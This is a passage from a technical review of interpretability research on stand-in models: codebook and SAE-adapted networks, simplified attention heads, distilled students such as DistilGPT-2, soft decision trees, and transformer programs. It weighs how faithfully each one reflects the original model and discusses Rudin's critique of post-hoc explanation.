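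Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network with the codebooks in place. In a one-layer model of children's stories, they put codebooks on the attention heads. The loss fell from 1.82 to 1.66, but a fine-tuned control without codebooks reached 1.57. In a 24-layer model of Wikipedia text with 410 million parameters, the control's loss was 2.41 and the codebook model's was 2.74, about the same as an ordinary fine-tuned model with 160 million parameters.

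Tamkin and colleagues also trained codebooks while keeping the original model's weights frozen. The story model predicted the next token correctly 47.1% of the time, compared with 57.9% when its weights could change. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the original's accuracy by only about 3 points, so most of this gap probably comes from weight changes that adapted the network to the codes. With frozen weights, the Wikipedia model's accuracy was 31.2%, lower than the 38.5% for a codebook model trained from random weights. They did not fully tune the settings for each version, but these results suggest that the codes are a poor substitute for the original's activations.

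The clearest evidence that a model's codes affect its predictions comes from a small transformer that learned to predict sequences of numbers. A machine with 100 states generated the sequences, and each state could lead only to certain others. Tamkin and colleagues found codes for individual states. When they replaced one state's codes with another's, a form of interchange intervention, the transformer's predictions shifted almost entirely to those for the new state.

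This is strong evidence about the altered network, but that network didn't behave much like the original. It produced valid successors 64% of the time, compared with 97% for the version without codebooks. Tamkin and colleagues write that "we are interpreting a new network rather than the original one".

### Adapting a model to an inserted SAE

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, begin with an SAE that someone has already trained on the original's activations. They insert it after a layer, so that later layers receive only its reconstruction. This raises the loss, because the reconstruction is imperfect. To bring the loss back down, they add a small correction to the weight matrices:

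new weights = W + A · B

W and the SAE stay frozen. A and B are narrow matrices, so the correction can change W only in a limited number of directions. Training minimises the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, whereas Tamkin and colleagues trained their models to predict text.

With one SAE in Google's Gemma 2 models, the correction removed 30% to 55% of the added loss. The improvement was larger when Chen and colleagues inserted several SAEs into Llama 3.1 8B:

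| SAEs inserted | Loss before adapting | Loss after adapting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| 7 | 7.83 | 2.78 |

Even so, when Chen and colleagues compared individual tokens, adapting the model had made the loss worse on 37% of them.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the adapted model computes its predictions differently from the original model. On 500,000 tokens, the adapted model's activations after the SAE were slightly closer to the original's than those of the unadapted model with the same SAE. Chen and colleagues conclude that adapting the model brings its computation closer to the original's.

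This rules out the possibility that the adapted model predicts well only by moving its activations further from the original model's. But the adapted layers have learned to compensate for the SAE's errors, which the original layers never had to do, so they may compute similar activations in a different way.

The effect of adaptation on an explanation depends on which layers are adapted. In the Gemma experiments, Chen and colleagues changed only the layers after the SAE. The SAE therefore receives the same activations as in the original model, and each feature is active on the same tokens. Only the way later layers use the features can differ. Adapting just the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the reduction in loss, so most of the other layers' weights can stay unchanged.

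In the Llama experiments, the correction covered all the layers, and later SAEs received the output of earlier ones. A feature in a later SAE may therefore respond to something that never occurs in the original model. Chen and colleagues have not shown that their method helps researchers find more faithful circuits.

### Did the original use these concepts?

Accurate concept scores, readable units and successful edits are evidence that a refitted model is understandable, but few of these experiments provide evidence about whether the original model used the same concepts.

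Koh and colleagues provide some evidence that a standard model may not represent the concepts clearly. They trained linear probes to read the bird attributes from their standard classifier's activations. The probes were wrong 9.3% of the time, while the joint bottleneck model's concept scores were wrong 3.1% of the time. This suggests that bottleneck training did more than reveal concepts already there, although the standard model could still represent the attributes in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

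A post-hoc bottleneck relies on similar probes, which can succeed even if the original model's decisions don't depend on the information they detect. A researcher could test for this dependence by shifting h along the vector for black wings and comparing how the outputs of the original and refitted models change. In the example with u and v, raising u by 1 raises the original's score for "crow" by 2 and the concept-only model's by 5. When both decision steps are linear, these effects can be calculated from the weights, so the test would need no extra images.

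For inserted SAEs, Chen and colleagues came close to such a test. They strengthened four features in the original and adapted models and measured how much this raised the likelihood each model assigned to texts on the matching topics, such as San Francisco. The increase was 0.4 to 2.5 points larger in the adapted model, on a 100-point scale. They count this as an improvement because it makes the model easier to steer, but the increases would be equal if the adapted model used the features exactly as the original does. They also tuned the strength of the change separately for each model, so the difference does not show how the two would respond to an identical change.

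## Simplified and distilled models as stand-ins

Researchers can simplify a trained model by keeping only the strongest patterns in its activations, or they can train a smaller or more readable model to imitate the whole original. Either stand-in can match the original on familiar inputs but differ from it on new ones.

### Simplifying what an attention head compares

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested simplifications that researchers often use to visualise a model. They applied them to an attention head's queries and keys. They collected these vectors on 1,000 training sequences and simplified them in two ways:

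- Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions that capture most of the variation in the vectors. The stand-in keeps the top few directions and discards the rest.
- Clustering sorts the vectors into groups. The stand-in replaces each vector with the centre of the nearest group.

They also tried one-hot attention, which needs no data and gives all of a head's attention to the token with the highest score. The rest of the model stays the same in every case, so each stand-in makes predictions that one can compare with the original's.

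The main original model was a two-layer transformer trained on 200,000 sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested at most ten deep. Friedman and colleagues measured how accurately it predicted closing brackets whose opening bracket was at least ten positions back. Its accuracy was perfect on bracket structures it had seen in training, nearly perfect on new structures, and about 75% on sequences with deeper nesting.

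The stand-in that kept only four of the 32 dimensions in the second layer's queries and keys made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar structures. On new structures it often disagreed with the original, which still answered almost perfectly. The stand-in with one-hot attention matched the original on both familiar and new structures, but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. A simplification can therefore make a model look worse or better at handling new inputs than it is, and a simplified model that matches the original on one kind of new input may not match it on another.

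Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time and compared the stand-ins with the original only on cases the original got right. The stand-ins agreed with the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when they simplified a head that helps copy words from earlier in the code. With 16 of this head's 64 dimensions left, agreement on repeated words was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages.

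The gap did not appear on Java code, where agreement was no lower with deeper nesting, perhaps because other clues in real code help predict a bracket. The models were small, and simplifying several heads at once might have caused larger errors.

### Why a stand-in fails at depth 11

The bracket model seems to work in two steps. Its first layer calculates the depth at each position, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Its second layer attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. After `( [ ]`, for example, the depths are 1, 2 and 1. The most recent opening bracket at depth 1 is `(`, so the next closing bracket should be `)`.

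One of the strongest patterns in the second layer's queries and keys is whether the depth is odd or even. This helps rule out half the depths but does not distinguish depth 11 from depth 9. If there is an open `{` at depth 9 and an open `[` at depth 11, a head that attends two levels too far out will predict `}` instead of `]`.

Friedman and colleagues compared the original model's mistakes with those of a stand-in that kept eight dimensions. At shallower depths, both models mistakenly attended to brackets two levels too high or too low. At depths 11 and 12, the original often succeeded where the stand-in failed. The stand-in correctly explained some of the original's errors, but it also predicted errors that the original did not make.

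The likely reason is that the original uses extra directions to represent deep nesting. Suppose each query and key has two numbers. One is −1 for odd depths and 1 for even depths, and the other is 0 up to depth 10 and 1 beyond it. A query at depth 11 is then (−1, 1). Its score is the dot product with each key:

| Key | Score with both numbers | Score with parity only |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 11: (−1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
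| Depth 9: (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The second number is always 0 in training sequences, so SVD fitted to those sequences discards it. The simplified model loses no information on inputs like these, but it can no longer distinguish the two brackets.

Fitting the simplification to deeper sequences might fix this case, but later work suggests that more varied data would not always be enough. In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a small network was trained to output two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It output both perfectly on new inputs, but the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance in its last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%. Keeping only the highest-variance directions could therefore remove a feature that half of the network's task depends on. The difference shrank when the network learned the hard feature first,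 so variance partly reflects the order of learning and is a poor guide to importance.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes the wider problem of detecting failures to generalise as a significant challenge for interpretability.

### What distillation constrains

Researchers call the original model the teacher and its distilled imitation the student. The usual loss, apart from a constant, is

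τ² · KL(softmax(z_t / τ) ‖ softmax(z_s / τ))

averaged over the training inputs. Here z_t and z_s are the teacher's and student's scores for each possible answer, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. A higher temperature τ makes the probabilities more even, so the student also learns how the teacher ranks unlikely answers. Many versions add an ordinary loss on the correct labels.

This loss does not measure intermediate steps. If L, the network that adds a and b first, were the student of R, which adds b and c first, its loss would be zero.

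In practice, students often do not even match their teachers' outputs. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, distilled image classifiers into students with the same design. A small student for handwritten digits agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test images. But on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, a ResNet-20 student agreed with its teacher only 77% of the time. A student distilled from five larger networks combined reached at most 86% agreement.

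The students had enough capacity to match their teachers, since they could have had the same weights, but training did not find such a solution. The ResNet-20 student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the training data after 300 passes, and 83% after 5,000. When Stanton and colleagues started the student from a mixture of 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random weights, agreement rose to nearly 100%. A mixture with 25% teacher weights was not enough. Altered models that start from the original's weights, such as GPT-2 without LayerNorm, therefore have an advantage over students that start from random ones.

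Even high agreement can mislead, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained other students in the same way on a different teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher almost as well as its own students did.

Later studies support the distinction between how well a student model performs and how closely it matches its teacher. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) again found that students never agreed completely with their teachers, although on small datasets the students that agreed more gained more from distillation. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation brought students closer to their teachers than ordinary fine-tuning did, but that this closeness was only weakly related to the students' performance.

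### Circuits in GPT-2's student

DistilGPT-2 is a student of GPT-2 small with six layers instead of twelve. Its developers started it from copies of every other GPT-2 layer. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared how the two models continue a sequence of numbers scattered among other words. Three important attention heads in GPT-2 had clear counterparts in the student. The table shows how much the preference for the right number fell when they ablated each head:

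| Role | GPT-2 head | Fall | DistilGPT-2 head | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | 33% | Layer 2, head 4 | 88% |
| Moves them to the last token | Layer 7, head 11 | 42% | Layer 3, head 11 | 73% |
| Attends to the last number | Layer 9, head 1 | 35% | Layer 4, head 1 | 78% |

The student also lacked one head that GPT-2 uses, and one of its MLP layers seemed to combine the work of two. The student relied much more on each remaining head, so someone who studied only the student would overestimate how much GPT-2 depends on any one of them. Haskins and Adams found that students of BERT and Llama also relied more heavily on a few components.

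Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, examined two tasks with well-studied circuits in GPT-2. In one, which was to complete a date range with a later year, GPT-2 gave later years a total probability of 0.855 and the distilled student gave them 0.750. An important attention head in GPT-2, head 1 in layer 9, closely matched head 1 in the student's layer 4, with an average correlation of 0.945 between their attention patterns.

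On the other task, indirect object identification, the student preferred the right name on only 35.2% of prompts, compared with 94.8% for GPT-2. This is worse than guessing, perhaps because the student favours whichever name appears more often, though Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not test this explanation. None of the student heads they matched to GPT-2's name-copying heads attended selectively to the right name.

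Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that a circuit survives if it fits within the student's six layers, and that the head for comparing years moved from GPT-2's layer 9 to the student's layer 4. That head may instead have been copied into layer 4 before distillation began. In each row of the table above, the two heads have the same number within their layer, which would be an unlikely coincidence unless the student's layers 2, 3 and 4 began as copies of GPT-2's layers 4, 7 and 9. Several of GPT-2's heads for the name task are in layers 8 and 10, which probably were not copied. Distilling GPT-2 into a six-layer student that starts from random weights would show whether depth or copying matters more to a circuit's survival.

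The evidence that the year circuit survived is also incomplete. Similar attention patterns do not establish a similar role, since some student heads had patterns that correlated at up to 0.78 with those of GPT-2's name-copying heads but did not copy names. Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge that they have not traced the full path from the starting year to the answer.

Haskins and Adams propose a single score for how well a student's computation matches its teacher's. They pair each teacher component with the most similar student component and average

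similarity × (1 − difference in influence)

over the pairs. Influence measures how much ablating a component harms the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the name task, GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 scored 0.92. But the figures Haskins and Adams report imply that the student preferred the wrong name on average there too. A high score is possible because a pair with no influence in either model contributes its full similarity. Many irrelevant but similar parts can therefore hide the loss of a few essential ones.

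Training could target the teacher's mechanism directly. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) assigns student heads to the teacher heads of a known circuit and checks whether their activations and causal importance become more alike. The circuit must still be found by other means first.

### Students written as trees

A student can also be a kind of model that people find easier to read. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, trained a tree to imitate a network that recognises handwritten digits. At each branching point, the tree calculates the probability of going right from the image x:

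P(right) = sigmoid(w · x + b)

Each endpoint of the tree holds a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits. To classify an image, the tree uses the endpoint that the image is most likely to reach. A person can then follow the path and inspect the pattern of pixels, w, that decided each turn.

The network was 99.21% accurate. A tree trained only on the correct labels reached 94.45%, and one that also learned from the network's outputs reached 96.76%. Because the second tree was 2.45 percentage points less accurate than the network, the two must disagree on at least 2.45% of test images.

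Frosst and Hinton say the tree "works in a completely different way" from the network, and they propose using it instead of the network, not as an account of it. The explanation then needs to be true only of the new model, as with the bird classifier that has a new bottleneck.

*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) links a decision tree more closely to the network it is distilled from by using the network's activations as well as its outputs. Its algorithm can build the tree efficiently, assuming the network represents each partial path through the tree as a direction in its activations. The tree would then consist of things the network represents, though the network might not use them to reach its answer.

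### Students written as programs

*Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) restricts a transformer from the start of training so that it can be converted into readable code, rather than extracting rules from an existing model. The conversion can still change the model, because a head may mix several possible inputs during training but can use only one in the final program. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) describes an addition model that got 90.5% of examples completely right partway through training. The program extracted at that point got only 14.2% completely right.

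Readable code makes some errors easier to find. One program, which counts how often each symbol appears in a list, made no mistakes on its test sample but answered 6 when given seven copies of 4. Reading the code showed that the program had counted the seven copies correctly but had no label for 7, because no training example needed one. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new models, all of which were correct on all 335,922 lists of one to seven items drawn from six symbols.

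In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) start instead from ordinary trained transformers. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations resemble those of a transformer. A transformer can be translated exactly into a RASP program if each LayerNorm can be replaced with a linear step. The translation of a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string had more than 16 million lines.

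Huang and colleagues then prune the program and replace its learned matrices with simple operations where possible. They accept a program if it reproduces all of the original's scored predictions on at least 90% of inputs. The 16 million lines shrank to three, which count the characters and choose the most common one.

The method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where the original model still worked on inputs longer than its training examples. It also succeeded on nine of 14 formal languages, such as balanced brackets, where the model handled longer inputs. It failed whenever the original model could not handle longer inputs, perhaps because such models do not follow a short program.

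Starting from an exact translation avoids the main weakness of distillation, since every part of the program initially corresponds to something in the original. The simplified program is less certain to match the original, because pruning can remove steps that the original takes, and up to 10% of inputs may give a different result. Huang and colleagues also simplified the programs and tested the match on the same range of inputs, up to 150 tokens. The original was trained on inputs of only up to 50 tokens, but the test does not show whether the program and the original would still agree at 300.

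### Rudin's argument against stand-ins

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining a model through a stand-in is a mistake when the decisions matter, as in medicine or criminal justice. The argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation of a black box is a separate model that reproduces most of its behaviour.
2. If the explanation were completely faithful, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original.
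3. If it is not completely faithful, it is wrong about the original on some inputs.
4. If people cannot tell when the explanation is wrong, they cannot trust it, or the model it is meant to explain.
5. People should therefore use models that are readable in the first place.

The second premise is too strong, because an explanation can be completely true and still leave things out. "L adds a and b first" is true of L but could not replace it. A stand-in that always gave the same answers could replace the original if it were equally practical to run, even if it worked differently. But some stand-ins that match exactly still depend on the original. In circuit tracing, for example, the local replacement model needs error terms from a run of the original.

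Rudin illustrates the third and fourth premises with an explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time and is therefore wrong 10% of the time. Anyone who can run both models can see when their answers differ and disregard the explanation in those cases. Comparing answers does not help when the models agree for different reasons, which Rudin considers a more important problem.

Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin points out that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a stand-in could predict the scores from race even if COMPAS used only those two. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

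### Limited domains and testable hypotheses

One reply to Rudin is that a stand-in may need to match the original only on the inputs where people will use it. This works best when the domain is small enough to check completely, as with the 335,922 lists, or when inputs outside it are easy to recognize. A user of the bracket model could reject the stand-in's explanations beyond depth 10. Such a boundary is much harder to draw for a language model that receives arbitrary text, and the results on unfamiliar programming languages show that agreement can fall without any obvious warning.

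Another reply is that researchers can use a stand-in to form hypotheses, then test them on the original. The eight-dimensional bracket model suggests that the original confuses depths two levels apart. Checking the original's attention confirmed this at shallow depths but showed that it was not the full explanation at greater depths. Because the conclusion rests on the test of the original, Rudin's fourth premise no longer applies.

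A hypothesis may predict behaviour without describing the mechanism. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. Under the first, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Under the second, the parentheses must also be properly nested. The string `)(` satisfies only the first rule. All the models were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in the training data, but they followed different rules on strings like `)(`.

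Li and colleagues looked for attention heads whose attention on familiar strings distinguished positions that violate proper nesting from those that do not. Models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to new strings. But when the researchers ablated the heads, they found that some suppressed the rule instead of supporting it. The attention patterns therefore helped predict a model's behavior without reliably showing the mechanism behind it.

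This supports using an unfaithful description for prediction, within limits. Li and colleagues could check the link between attention and behaviour across hundreds of models trained on the same task, but someone with a single large model has no comparable set of models to check. Also, amplifying those heads to strengthen the nesting rule could weaken it instead.
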